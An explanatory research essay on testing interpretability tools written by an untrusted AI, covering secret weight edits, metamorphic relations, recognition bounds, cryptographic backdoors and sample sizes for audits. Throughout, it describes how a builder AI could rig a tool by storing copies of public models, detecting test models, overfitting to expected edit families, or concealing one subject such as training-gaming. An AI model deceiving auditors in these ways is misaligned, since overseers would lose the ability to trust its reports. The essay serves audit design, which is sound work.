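# Hiding Test Edits from the AI That Builds an Interpretability Tool

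## Before-and-after checks on analysis tools, and how a tool can cheat them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time over many examples, and nobody chooses them individually. When the network runs, it combines the weights with the input in a series of steps, and the intermediate numbers it computes are called activations. A large language model has billions of weights, and looking at them reveals almost nothing about what information the model has stored or why it answers as it does. Interpretability is the field that tries to find this out.

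An analysis tool is a program or model that reports what a neural network has learned or how it works. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied three tools that read activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a short list of features, each with a caption. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in free-form prose. An activation oracle answers a question about an activation. Other tools use only the network's weights.

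AI systems now do some interpretability work themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes pipelines in which AI agents find features, explain them and grade the explanations with little human help. Suppose an AI system (the builder) has written an analysis tool, and the people who must decide whether to rely on it (the auditor) do not trust the builder. The auditor can change a model in a known way and check whether the tool's report changes to match. The tool might pass because it works, but it might also pass because it can tell a test model from an ordinary one, or because it handles only the sorts of changes its builder expected. The obvious remedy is to make the changes secret, varied and random, but how much this helps is an open question.

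### Why nobody holds the answer key

The true causes of a real model's behaviour are usually unknown, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, so there is no correct report to check an explanation against. Answers are also hardest to confirm for the questions developers most want help with. For example, Anthropic has used interpretability tools to investigate whether a model internally represented that it was being evaluated when its written output did not mention it, and hedged most of the findings. Barez and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for evaluating interpretability methods, and leave open whether explanations of a network's inner workings have an objective ground truth.

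Researchers can test an interpretability tool by planting a known behavior in a model for it to find. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* did this in 2023 with trojans, which are hidden responses to a chosen trigger, and measured whether interpretability tools helped people find them. This method checks the tool only on the planted behavior and leaves everything else it reports about the same model unchecked.

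### Checking relations between outputs

Software testers met this difficulty decades ago. They use the term "oracle" for a way to tell whether an output is correct, and many programs have none. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed checking how outputs relate to one another when nobody can check each output on its own.

One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. It reports that the shortest distance from *c* to *a* is 34, which nobody can verify directly in a large network. But if no link is one-way, the distance from *a* to *c* must be the same, so the tester swaps the ends and runs the program again. The tester can also take a point *b* on the reported route and check that the distances from *c* to *b* and from *b* to *a* add up to 34. Chen and colleagues put a bug into such a program, and these extra runs together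 exposed it.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition. For a program that maps inputs in a set X to outputs in a set Y, a metamorphic relation is a subset R of Xⁿ × Yⁿ, with n at least 2, which is a condition on several inputs and their outputs taken together. The tester picks source inputs, derives follow-up inputs from them by a rule, runs the program on all of them and checks whether R holds. Satisfying R is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. For example, a program that returned zero for every pair of points would satisfy both route relations.

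A failed check can also mislead. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) reports about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models. The researchers examined 937 violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults. In the other cases, the rule for changing the input had often changed its meaning by accident, or the two outputs differed but were both acceptable.

### The method applied to explanations

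*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) applied the technique to SHAP and LIME, two popular explanation methods that score each input feature for its part in a prediction. The researchers trained 85 models of six types on each of two tasks, predicting California house values and the quality ratings of red wines, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. That left 16 models for housing and 27 for wine, all about equally accurate, but they could rely on different features. The researchers then made small changes to features on 50 test inputs and checked five relations. The table gives the share of applicable cases in which each relation failed.

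| Relation that should hold | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging the top-scored feature moves the prediction more than nudging the bottom-scored one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, nudging it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each responds more to its own than the other model does | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
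| Nudging a feature with a near-zero score leaves the prediction and explanation alone | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features stand in the ratio of their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The methods rank features tolerably well but measure them badly. The third row matters most for auditing because it shows whether a difference between two reports reflects a difference between the two models. Mostly it did not. The reports also rarely differed, with top features disagreeing in 10 to 12% of cases under SHAP and in 3% or fewer under LIME. LIME named the same feature for nearly every model, and Spieker and colleagues cannot say whether that feature really dominated or LIME flattens differences. They couldn't tell because nobody knew how the models differed, whereas an auditor who creates the difference does know.

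### The before-and-after check

Write T(M) for the tool's report on a model M. An edit e is a deliberate change to the weights whose intended effect, d(e), the auditor knows. The before-and-after check is then a metamorphic relation with M as the source input and the edited model e(M) as the follow-up:

T(e(M)) = T(M), with d(e) and nothing else changed.

The tool's report on the edited model should differ from its report on the original only in the property that was edited. A null edit changes the model's weights but nothing the tool is supposed to find, so the two reports should match.

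Some methods have failed even the crude half of this relation, that *something* should change. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) recounts a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some explanation methods produce similar outputs even after the model's parameters change. Passing the check proves less than failing it, because the check looks only at differences between the two reports and so misses any error that appears in both.

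Auditors can edit a model in several ways. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a small, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter takes less compute. It keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the edited layer uses W + BA. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 8, that means training about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. A rank-one edit, the narrowest kind, can replace a single fact. An edit family is the set of all edits that one kind of procedure makes.

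The edit also has to do what the auditor thinks it does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compared two AI systems that edited written descriptions of activations. One produced valid edits 99.3% of the time. The other did so only 68.4% of the time, mostly because it also rewrote surrounding material, and these extra changes inflated the measured effect about sevenfold. Those edits were to text, but an imprecise edit to a model's weights could distort a check in the same way. It could also cause a good tool to fail the check because the tool correctly reported the unintended changes.

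Suppose a public language model attributes *Finlandia* to Sibelius, and the auditor edits it to answer Grieg. For the original model, a working tool lists *Finlandia* with Sibelius among thousands of other associations. For the edited model, it lists *Finlandia* with Grieg and leaves the other lines unchanged, so it rightly passes the check.

Suppose instead that the builder includes a copy of the public model and a plausible, pre-written report in the tool. The tool compares the weights it receives with the stored copy. If they match, it prints the report. If they almost match, it runs both models on a long list of factual questions, finds the one they answer differently, changes the corresponding line of the report and prints the result. The output is identical to the good tool's, so the check passes. But for a model with no stored copy, its report would be guesswork. Anything the prepared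 report leaves out is also missing from the output, both before and after the edit.

Comparing two models is a legitimate method, which Barez and colleagues cover as "model diffing", but it is fraudulent to present the comparison as a reading of one model.

### Recognition and overfitting

The rigged tool cheats by detecting that a model is a test and behaving differently because of it. An overfitted tool works on the edits its builder knew or expected and fails on others, whether or not it can recognize a test. If every practice edit was a rank-one change in the middle layers, the tool may detect only changes of that kind. It would then miss Grieg if the auditor had put him in the model by fine-tuning on a thousand conversations.

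The overfitted tool and the rigged tool need different tests. A single fine-tuned model might expose the overfitted tool, while a hundred more rank-one edits would not. Adding fine-tuned models would not expose the rigged tool as long as they all descend from a public model that the tool has a copy of.

An analysis tool can show a mild form of recognition even when nobody is trying to deceive. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of small image classifiers as plain text and used it as an analysis tool. One classifier came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and Claude named the dataset with 90% confidence. Ahmed then reordered the network's outputs, which moved the vehicle classes to new positions and left accuracy unchanged. This is a before-and-after check, since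 the class names in the report should have moved too. Claude found the vehicle group at its new positions but still named classes in the usual CIFAR-10 order, and it got all nine pairs of classes it interpreted wrong. After Ahmed scrambled the weights, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. Ahmed ran each of these controls only once, and Claude recognized a famous dataset rather than a test. But the mechanism is the same, because Claude's familiarity with the dataset supplied the content of its report.

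The results of Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a tool could overfit without anyone intending it to. Their three activation-reading tools had all helped investigators find behaviours that researchers had planted by narrow fine-tuning. On behaviours that arose naturally, none of the tools improved an AI agent's predictions of how changing the prompt would change what the model did. This held for two target models and three families of predicting agent. They argue that the likely reason is that a planted quirk shows up as an odd concept with no source in the prompt, so flagging it is often enough, while natural behaviours provide no such clue. A tool could therefore pass many checks on planted changes and still be of little use on an ordinary model.

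### Three kinds of builder

Barez and colleagues warn that automating interpretability with less human involvement increases the risk of systematic errors, reward hacking (raising a score without doing the task it is meant to measure) and deceptive explanations. Each of these risks comes from a different kind of builder.

A careless builder overfits accidentally, by fitting the tool to the quirks of the edits it used during development. Because this builder isn't trying to cheat, the auditor can tell it what went wrong and expect an honest repair. The main precaution is to keep some edits out of development and save them for testing.

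A builder that seeks a high score will use any method that raises it, including stored answers and copies of public models. It doesn't care what the tool reports about any particular subject. Its shortcuts stop working when the test no longer matches them, and the auditor can then see the score fall.

A builder that is deliberately concealing something is much harder to catch. It aims to keep one subject out of the tool's reports, perhaps signs that a later model games its own training, and it has good reason to make the tool excellent at everything else, because an auditor would reject a poor one. Test edits on unrelated subjects, such as composers, wouldn't reveal the omission, but edits on the concealed subject would, unless the tool recognizes them as tests and reports them truthfully while still omitting real cases.

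Four defences are available to the auditor, and they do different jobs.

| Defence | What the auditor does | What it answers | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Withholds the test edits and their answers | Recited answers | A tool that spots any edited model, whatever the edit |
| Randomness | Draws targets and strengths by chance after the builder hands over the tool | Guessed edits and prepared responses to them | A tool that works only on the family in use |
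| Variety | Draws from several edit families | Overfitting to one family | Traces that all the families share |
| Held-out family | Keeps back a family that the builder has neither seen nor received results on | Overfitting to every known family | Recognition, and failures on changes unlike any of the families |

A held-out family may be enough for the careless builder. Secrecy and randomness are the main defenses against the score-seeking one. All four defenses leave a gap against concealment, because they hide which edit the auditor made but not the fact that the auditor made one, and edits can leave traces that a program can detect. Closing the gap requires test models that resemble the models the tool will be used on.

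### How near existing studies come

No study published by early December 2026 appears to run the whole scheme, in which an untrusted AI builds a tool for interpreting neural networks and auditors then test it on secret edits from families the builder has never seen. The closest is *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), in which AI coding agents wrote prediction models for tables of data, each of which prints a description of itself. Each prediction model was scored on how often a language model could answer questions about its behaviour from that description alone. The agents could see 43 of the 200 tests, and the researchers held back the other 157. Some of the resulting tools did well on the visible tests and much worse on the hidden ones, often because their descriptions recited the visible tests' answers, which the instructions had forbidden. Most tools did not show this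 drop, and among them, scores on the two sets correlated at 0.65.

That is good evidence that hidden tests catch recitation. It is weaker evidence that they catch overfitting to a family, because the researchers split the tests at random and the hidden ones came from the same six categories as the visible ones. The experiment also used small statistical models of tabular data and did not edit them.

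Anthropic's 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* includes a secret change to the model, which Singh and colleagues' work does not. One team trained a language model to have a hidden objective and gave it to four other teams without telling them what the objective was. Three of the four found it. But the investigators were people, whose honesty was not in doubt, and they examined only one altered model.

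## Theory: tests that a tool cannot tell from ordinary use

An auditor tests an analysis tool on one set of models to decide whether to trust its reports on another. This inference is reliable only to the extent that the two sets are similar, and probability theory gives an exact limit on how wrong it can be.

### The recognition bound

Let P be the distribution from which the auditor draws test models, and Q the distribution of models on which people use the tool. Let F be the set of models on which the tool's report is wrong. The auditor can estimate P(F), the failure rate in testing, but wants to know Q(F), the failure rate in use.

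Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, defines the total variation distance between two distributions as the largest difference in the probability they give to any single set A:

TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, taken over all sets A.

F is one of those sets, so its difference cannot exceed the largest one. Therefore

Q(F) ≤ P(F) + TV(P, Q).

The derivation holds regardless of how the tool works or what its builder wanted. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) uses the same step to bound the accuracy of tampered networks. If tampered training produces networks within distance ε of honestly trained ones, and the honest ones tell cats from dogs with 99% accuracy, the tampered ones must reach at least 99% − ε.

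The total variation distance (TV) also measures how well a program can guess whether a model it receives is a test or in use. The program's distinguishing advantage is how much more often it guesses "in use" for models in use than for tests, and TV is the highest advantage any program could have. If tests and ordinary models arrive equally often, the best program guesses correctly with probability (1 + TV)/2. The table applies this to a tool that fails on 1% of test models.

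| Highest advantage | Best rate of correct guesses | Highest possible failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 81% |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 100% |

An advantage of 0.1 allows eleven times as many failures in use as under test, even though the guesser does only slightly better than chance. When the advantage is near 1, the bound places almost no limit on failures in use.

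A tool can come very close to the limit. Suppose a tenth of the models in use are larger than any the auditor tests, and the rest are just like the test models. A tool that fails on 1% of the test models and misreports every larger model would fail on 10.9% of the models in use.

P and Q have to cover everything that reaches the tool, including file names, timestamps and number formats. Withholding some of this can reduce the distance between P and Q but cannot increase it. For example, a tool that receives activations on a few prompts has less information than one that receives all the weights.

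Nobody can calculate the distance for models with billions of weights, and no method estimates it reliably from a modest sample without further assumptions. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) handles a similar problem for AI agents' tasks by fixing a finite list of categories in advance and comparing how often each one occurs in evaluation and in deployment. This comparison can understate the distance because it misses differences within a category. The auditor can also train programs to recognize edited models, as several research groups have done. The distance is at least as large as the advantage of any such program, but a program's failure proves very little because a better one may exist.

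### Tools with limited computing power

The total variation distance allows for a guesser with unlimited time, which no real tool has. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard from cryptography, which counts two distributions as indistinguishable if every efficient algorithm has a negligible advantage at telling them apart. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and "negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of that size.

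Let α be the highest advantage that any program within the tool's computing limits can reach. It may be far smaller than the total variation distance. The bound then becomes

Q(F) ≤ P(F) + α.

The proof uses the tool to build a guesser, which runs the tool on a model, checks the report, and guesses "in use" if the report is wrong. This guesser's advantage is Q(F) − P(F), so that difference cannot exceed α. But the guesser needs an efficient way to check the report, and for ordinary models the correct answers aren't known. A narrower claim holds even without such a check. If a tool contains a routine that decides when to deceive, that routine is itself a guesser, so its probability of choosing deception can be at most α higher in use than under test. This claim gives no protection against a tool that is simply bad at ordinary models.

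A worse problem is that α has to allow for programs containing the builder's secrets. A builder that also helps to train later models could put a secret mark in them and write the tool to misreport only marked models. Srivastava proves a related result using trapdoor functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. A deployed system that receives the secret can behave unsafely, while an efficient evaluator without it has only a negligible chance of telling the system from a safe one. Similarly, every detector the auditor trains might do no better than chance while the tool's own advantage is 1.

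### Self-testing programs

For some mathematical functions, a tester can make the advantage exactly zero. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, showed how to test a program with random queries and then get correct answers from it even if it is sometimes wrong. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains that the user can choose any probability below 1 with which the tester and the corrector will each be right.

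Their linearity test is the simplest case. The program f takes a string of n bits and returns one bit. Adding two strings means adding them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, so 0110 + 1010 = 1100. The function is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for every x and y, which is the same as saying that f adds up some fixed selection of the input's bits. The test has four steps:

1. Pick two strings, x and y, independently and uniformly at random.
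2. Compute z = x + y.
3. Ask the program for f(x), f(y) and f(z), one at a time.
4. Accept if f(z) = f(x) + f(y), and otherwise reject.

The string z is as random as x and y, because adding a uniformly random y to any x makes every result equally likely. Each query taken alone therefore has the same distribution as a random input, so a fixed program with no memory cannot distinguish it from one. Moshkovitz (2016) notes in *Lecture 16*, from a course on complexity theory, that three queries are the fewest that can work.

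*Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, by Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, relates the test's rejection rate to the share of inputs on which f differs from the nearest linear function. For bit strings, the rejection rate is at least as large as that share. A program that the test rejects 1% of the time therefore agrees with some linear function on at least 99% of inputs.

The program might compute the wrong linear function, since one that always returns zero passes every time. To find out, the tester picks a random string r, flips its *i*-th bit and compares the program's answers on the two strings. The answers should differ if the correct function includes bit *i* and match otherwise. This is a simple before-and-after check, but the original and changed strings are each uniformly random, so neither reveals the test on its own.

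The corrector uses the same trick. To get the answer for x from a program that is wrong on at most an eighth of inputs, it picks a random y, queries the program for f(y) and f(x + y), and adds the results. Each query has at most a one-in-eight chance of being answered wrongly, so the sum is right at least three times in four, and a majority vote over many rounds is nearly certain to be right. This works even if the program is rigged to give a wrong answer for one particular x, because the program receives only random strings.

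### Where a neural analysis tool breaks the conditions

That last property would be very useful to an auditor facing a builder that is concealing one subject, but it depends on convenient arithmetic. Adding a random string hides x completely, and a second query removes the string's effect from the answer. Nobody knows how to blend a language model with a random one so that reports on the blend and on the random model together yield the report on the original.

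The auditor also cannot draw random models the way one draws random strings. A network with random weights does nothing useful and does not resemble a model in use, and training a large model from scratch is expensive. In practice, auditors edit a few existing models, which may be public.

The linearity test also fails against a program with memory. Such a program can answer the first two queries arbitrarily, detect that the third string is the sum of the others, and return the sum of its earlier answers, so it always passes. Shuffling the queries doesn't help, because in this arithmetic each of the three strings is the sum of the other two. Three independent random 64-bit strings would fit that pattern only about once in 18 billion billion tries, so the pattern almost certainly means the program is being tested. *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings*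 (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1989) treats programs that adapt to earlier queries as a separate subject.

A running copy of an analysis tool that receives both the original and the edited model is in the same position. Two models with billions of weights don't match in all but one layer by coincidence, and the tool can find the edit by subtracting one model's weights from the other's. So the auditor should give each model to a fresh copy of the tool, with no shared storage or network connection between the copies.

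Memory also lets a tool combine weak clues. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), a paper on detecting tampered AI deployments, proves that N independent samples raise the distinguishing advantage at most N-fold. Srivastava gives a tighter bound of 1 − (1 − τ)^N on the distance for N samples, where τ is the distance for one. With τ = 0.01, a copy of the tool that examines one model has an advantage of at most 0.01, but a copy that remembers 100 models from the same source could reach 0.63.

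Using fresh copies of the tool doesn't stop its builder from including a public model in every copy, as in the *Finlandia* example. Each copy can then compare the model it is given with the public one. To prevent this, the auditor must start from a model that the builder has never had.

### Tools that need both models

Some tools compare two models by design, so separating the pair would leave nothing to test. The recognition bound still applies, with P as the distribution of test pairs and Q as the distribution of pairs in use, for example a model before and after a month of further training.

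That month of training changes nearly every weight, while a rank-one edit changes one matrix in one simple way, so the edit alone is a very poor imitation of it. A better test pair would combine the edit with a real training run. The auditor would then know only part of the right answer, and would have to check that the report includes the planted change without treating everything else in it as an error.

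A tool's comparisons of models should also satisfy relations like those in the linearity test. If the auditor swaps the two models, every reported gain should become a loss. With three versions A, B and C, the changes from A to B and from B to C should add up to the change from A to C. A fresh copy of the tool can compare each pair, so that no copy receives all three versions. These relations test only consistency, so a tool that always omits the same subject would satisfy them.

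### Disguises that keep a model's function

For a neural network, the closest equivalent to a random mask is a change to the weights that leaves every output unchanged. In *Secret Coordinates*, Choi studied such changes as a way to publish a model that outsiders can run but can't easily edit. An auditor can use the same changes to stop a tool from matching a test model with a stored copy.

Reordering is the easiest edit. Shuffling the neurons in a layer of 4,096, and the weights into and out of them in the same way, leaves the output unchanged. The number of possible orders has about 13,000 digits. Rescaling works for ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights coming in and halving those going out has effects that cancel.

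Rotation mixes the internal coordinates instead of relabelling them. If a network multiplies its input by a matrix A and then by a matrix B, the auditor can replace A with RA and B with BRᵀ, where R is a rotation. Since RᵀR is the identity,

(BRᵀ)(RA) = BA.

A nonlinear function between the two matrices usually prevents the cancellation, so only some parts of a language model allow it. One is the attention mechanism, which determines what earlier text the model uses. It allows the cancellation within each of its parallel units, called heads.

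A rotation hides the coordinates in which an edit was local. Choi considers an edit that strengthens some internal features and weakens others by the same total amount. This edit changes only the diagonal of a d-by-d matrix. After a random rotation, on average only 2/(d + 2) of the edit's squared size remains on the diagonal, or about 0.05% for d = 4,096. A tool that looks for changes to individual features would find almost nothing.

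However, a tool can undo much of this. It can work from the input forward, rescaling each neuron's incoming weights to a standard length and then sorting the neurons by their first weight, which removes both shuffling and rescaling. It can cancel a rotation by comparing the product BA instead of the separate matrices. Choi also describes searching for the transformation that brings the disguised model closest to a public reference model. An invertible change of coordinates also doesn't change the rank of an edit, so a rank-one edit is still rank-one after the disguise.

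Even a disguise that nobody could undo would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A tool that can run the model can still recognize the public model from its answers to a few hundred questions. Disguises are therefore most useful against tools that match weights and cannot run the model.

They also make good null edits, but only if the auditor considers what the tool is supposed to report. A tool that lists a model's beliefs should give the same list after a shuffle, and one that refers to neurons by number should give new numbers. In a more extreme case, Goldwasser and colleagues put three copies of a network side by side and add a final majority vote. The result computes the same function, but slightly changing any one weight never changes the output, because the other two copies outvote the changed one. Every gradient (a measure of how the output responds to small changes in the weights)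 is therefore zero, so even a good tool that relies on these gradients would get no information from them.

### A visible edit in an invisible test

A working tool has to detect that the edited model attributes *Finlandia* to Grieg, but no tool should be able to tell that an auditor planted that attribution. These requirements are compatible because they concern different comparisons.

Let c be a property, such as attributing *Finlandia* to Grieg. Let P_c be the distribution of test models that have the property, and Q_c the distribution of models in use that have it. The earlier argument gives

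Q_c(F) ≤ P_c(F) + TV(P_c, Q_c).

Models with the property should be easy to tell from models without it, or the tool has nothing to report. But models that the auditor gave the property to should be hard to tell from models that acquired it naturally.

This suggests that Grieg was a bad choice. Hardly any model in ordinary use would make that mistake, so the mistake itself reveals that the model is a test, however neatly the auditor made the edit. It would be better to edit a trait that already varies among ordinary models, such as how readily they agree with a user's opinion.

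Treating each property separately also matters for concealment. If one model in a thousand games its own training, a tool that misses every such model can have an overall failure rate of only 0.1%. The auditor therefore needs the bound for that property alone. This requires test models that resemble real examples of the property, but nobody may have any real examples.

One tempting way out is to make edits ever fainter until no program can find their traces. Pushed far enough, that destroys the test.

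### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company secretly builds in a backdoor. With the right key, it can alter a few minor details of any application and reverse the decision. The bank won't find the backdoor, however much it tests the program.

One construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier treats part of each input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the input specifies, and otherwise it behaves as before. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. Someone who reads the altered network may still notice the part that checks signatures.

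The other constructions hide the backdoor even from someone who can read every weight. One applies to networks with a single hidden layer of cosine units, where the first layer's weights are random and training sets only the output layer. Each unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)) from the input x, a random vector g and a random shift b. The attacker picks a secret direction ω and draws each g so that g·ω is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding ω to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and so flips the classification. Telling these vectors from ordinary random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe even quantum computers cannot solve efficiently.

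| Construction | Networks covered | What the detector may examine | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | Outputs only | One-way functions exist: easy to compute, hard to reverse |
| Random cosine features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer with random weights | All weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
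| Random ReLU features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer with random weights | All weights and training data | Finding a sparse pattern planted in random data is hard |
| Random first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks under the conditions below | All weights, with unlimited computing power | None |

The backdoor from Bogdanov and colleagues lets its owner find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. It requires a frozen random first layer that compresses its input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and inputs made of whole numbers in a limited range. The distance between tampered and untampered networks falls towards zero as the first layer compresses more.

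Suppose an auditor used one of the fully hidden backdoors as a test edit. For any efficient tool, nobody could efficiently tell the report on the edited model from the report on the unedited one, because otherwise running the tool and examining its report would detect the backdoor. A working tool would miss the edit as often as a fraudulent one, so the auditor would learn nothing about either from a failed check. The signature construction is only slightly more useful. A tool that reads weights might find it, but a tool that only observes outputs would miss it, however good the tool was.

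These constructions still differ greatly from ordinary edits to language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proofs for fully visible weights cover only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. An extension to arbitrary networks relies on scrambling programs with a cryptographic technique that is still impractical.

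Fine-tuning on labelled examples can't hide a change this thoroughly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose trigger condition reaches the model only through its training labels. A training procedure that installs the condition has in effect learned it, so an investigator with the same number of labelled examples can rerun the procedure and learn it too. If the condition is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it.

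Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on whether the number at one secret position was large. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models recognized new triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and investigators given the same number of examples reached 85–93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and neither the attackers' models nor the investigators did better than chance.

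The result favours fine-tuned test edits, since a working tool has at least some chance of finding them. But Kaneko's investigators started with labelled examples of the trigger, whereas an analysis tool usually gets only the model and has to discover what to look for.

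## Theory: how many edits to run and how many results to release

The two parts of the recognition bound are the tool's failure rate on test models and the distance between those models and the ones in use. Running more edits improves only the estimate of the failure rate. The auditor has to work out how high the true rate could be from the results of a limited number of edits.

### Independent edits and no failures

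Suppose the auditor draws n edits independently and the tool reports every one correctly. A tool with a true failure rate of p would do this with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

So if 59 edits run without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. Being equally confident that it is below 1% takes 299. Quality Digest calls the same formula the "success run theorem" and describes it as a common way for manufacturers to decide how many items to inspect. The rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a quicker version that puts the upper limit at 3/n.

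"95% confidence" means that a tool at or above the limit would have passed at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular tool has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that also depends on how often the builder submits bad tools.

A rule that allows no failures often rejects good tools. A tool that fails on 1% of edits passes 59 in a row only 55% of the time. If the auditor allows one failure, the 5% limit requires 93 edits instead of 59, but the same tool passes 76% of the time.

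Null edits need a separate count because a tool that always reports a change might do well on real edits but would fail every null one. Each property the auditor cares about also needs its own count. With ten properties, a 5% limit on each takes 590 edits in total, or 1,040 if all ten limits are to hold together at 95% confidence.

These limits apply only to test models. If a program could distinguish test models from models in use with an advantage of 0.1, running 299 edits instead of 59 would lower the limit on the failure rate in use only from 15% to 11%. The auditor would then do better to spend the money on more realistic test models.

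### Edits from the same family

Independence is the weakest assumption here. If a tool can't read low-rank adapters at all, it will fail on all fifty adapter edits, and the last forty-nine add almost nothing to what the auditor learned from the first. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on benchmarking language models, credits to Kish:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

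Here m is the number of edits per family and r is the correlation between the tool's results on two edits from the same family. Dividing the total number of edits by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent edits. When r is 1, each family counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out for exam questions that share a reading passage.

Suppose 300 edits come in 6 families of 50, with a correlation of 0.5 between edits in the same family. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 300 edits give about as much information as 12 independent ones. The table shows the equivalent number for other arrangements.

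| Arrangement | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 families of 10 (60 edits) | 32 | 11 | 6 |
| 6 families of 50 (300 edits) | 51 | 12 | 6 |
| 30 families of 10 (300 edits) | 158 | 55 | 30 |
| 60 families of 5 (300 edits) | 214 | 100 | 60 |

At a correlation of 0.5, raising the number of edits in each of the six families from 10 to 50 gives the auditor the equivalent of about one more independent edit.

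The 0.5 is an assumption, and it is high compared with other fields. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives 0.00 to 0.20 as the usual range for groups of students. Edit families are probably more uniform than student groups, because a single routine may determine whether the tool can handle a whole family, but that is a guess.

Estimating r from six families wouldn't be enough. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for the standard corrections, and with 11 to 20 groups, tests give false alarms 8–12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the usual confidence intervals also fail in small evaluations with grouped questions, and uses a Bayesian model that includes the groups instead.

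With so few families, the cautious choice is to set r to 1 and count families instead of edits. If the tool passes all 6 held-out families, it could still fail on up to 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%, of new ones. Lowering this limit to 20% takes 14 families, to 10% takes 29, and to 5% takes 59.

Even the 39% figure holds only if the six families are a random sample of the kinds of change the tool will be used on, and nobody has a list of those kinds to sample from. If all six families use supervised fine-tuning, for example, the figure doesn't apply to changes made by reinforcement learning.

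### A contest over families

A builder that wants to pass can write special handling for the families it expects. Suppose the builder and the auditor both know a list of 20 possible families. The builder prepares the tool for 12 of them and hands it over, and the auditor then draws 4 families at random. If the tool fails on every family it wasn't prepared for, it escapes only when all four draws fall among the 12:

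(12 × 11 × 10 × 9) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) ≈ 10%.

So the auditor catches it about 90% of the time. The table varies both sides' effort.

| Families the builder prepared for | Auditor draws 2 | Auditor draws 4 | Auditor draws 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 85% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 12 of 20 | 65% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 16 of 20 | 37% | 62% | 90% |
| 19 of 20 | 10% | 20% | 40% |

The contest works well against a builder that cuts corners but badly against one that leaves a single gap, which may be exactly what a builder that is concealing something wants.

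Several assumptions favour the auditor. One is that the tool fails completely on unprepared families. If it works on 4 of the 8 unprepared families, the auditor's chance of catching it drops from 90% to 62%, the same as if the builder had prepared for 16. If it fails on only a tenth of the edits in each unprepared family, the auditor catches it 52% of the time with 5 edits per family and 88% of the time with 29.

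The draw also has to give every family the same chance. Some families take much less work to produce than others, and an auditor who favours them makes it easy for the builder to choose which families to prepare for. If all the draws came from the 12 families that take the least work, a builder that had prepared for those would never lose.

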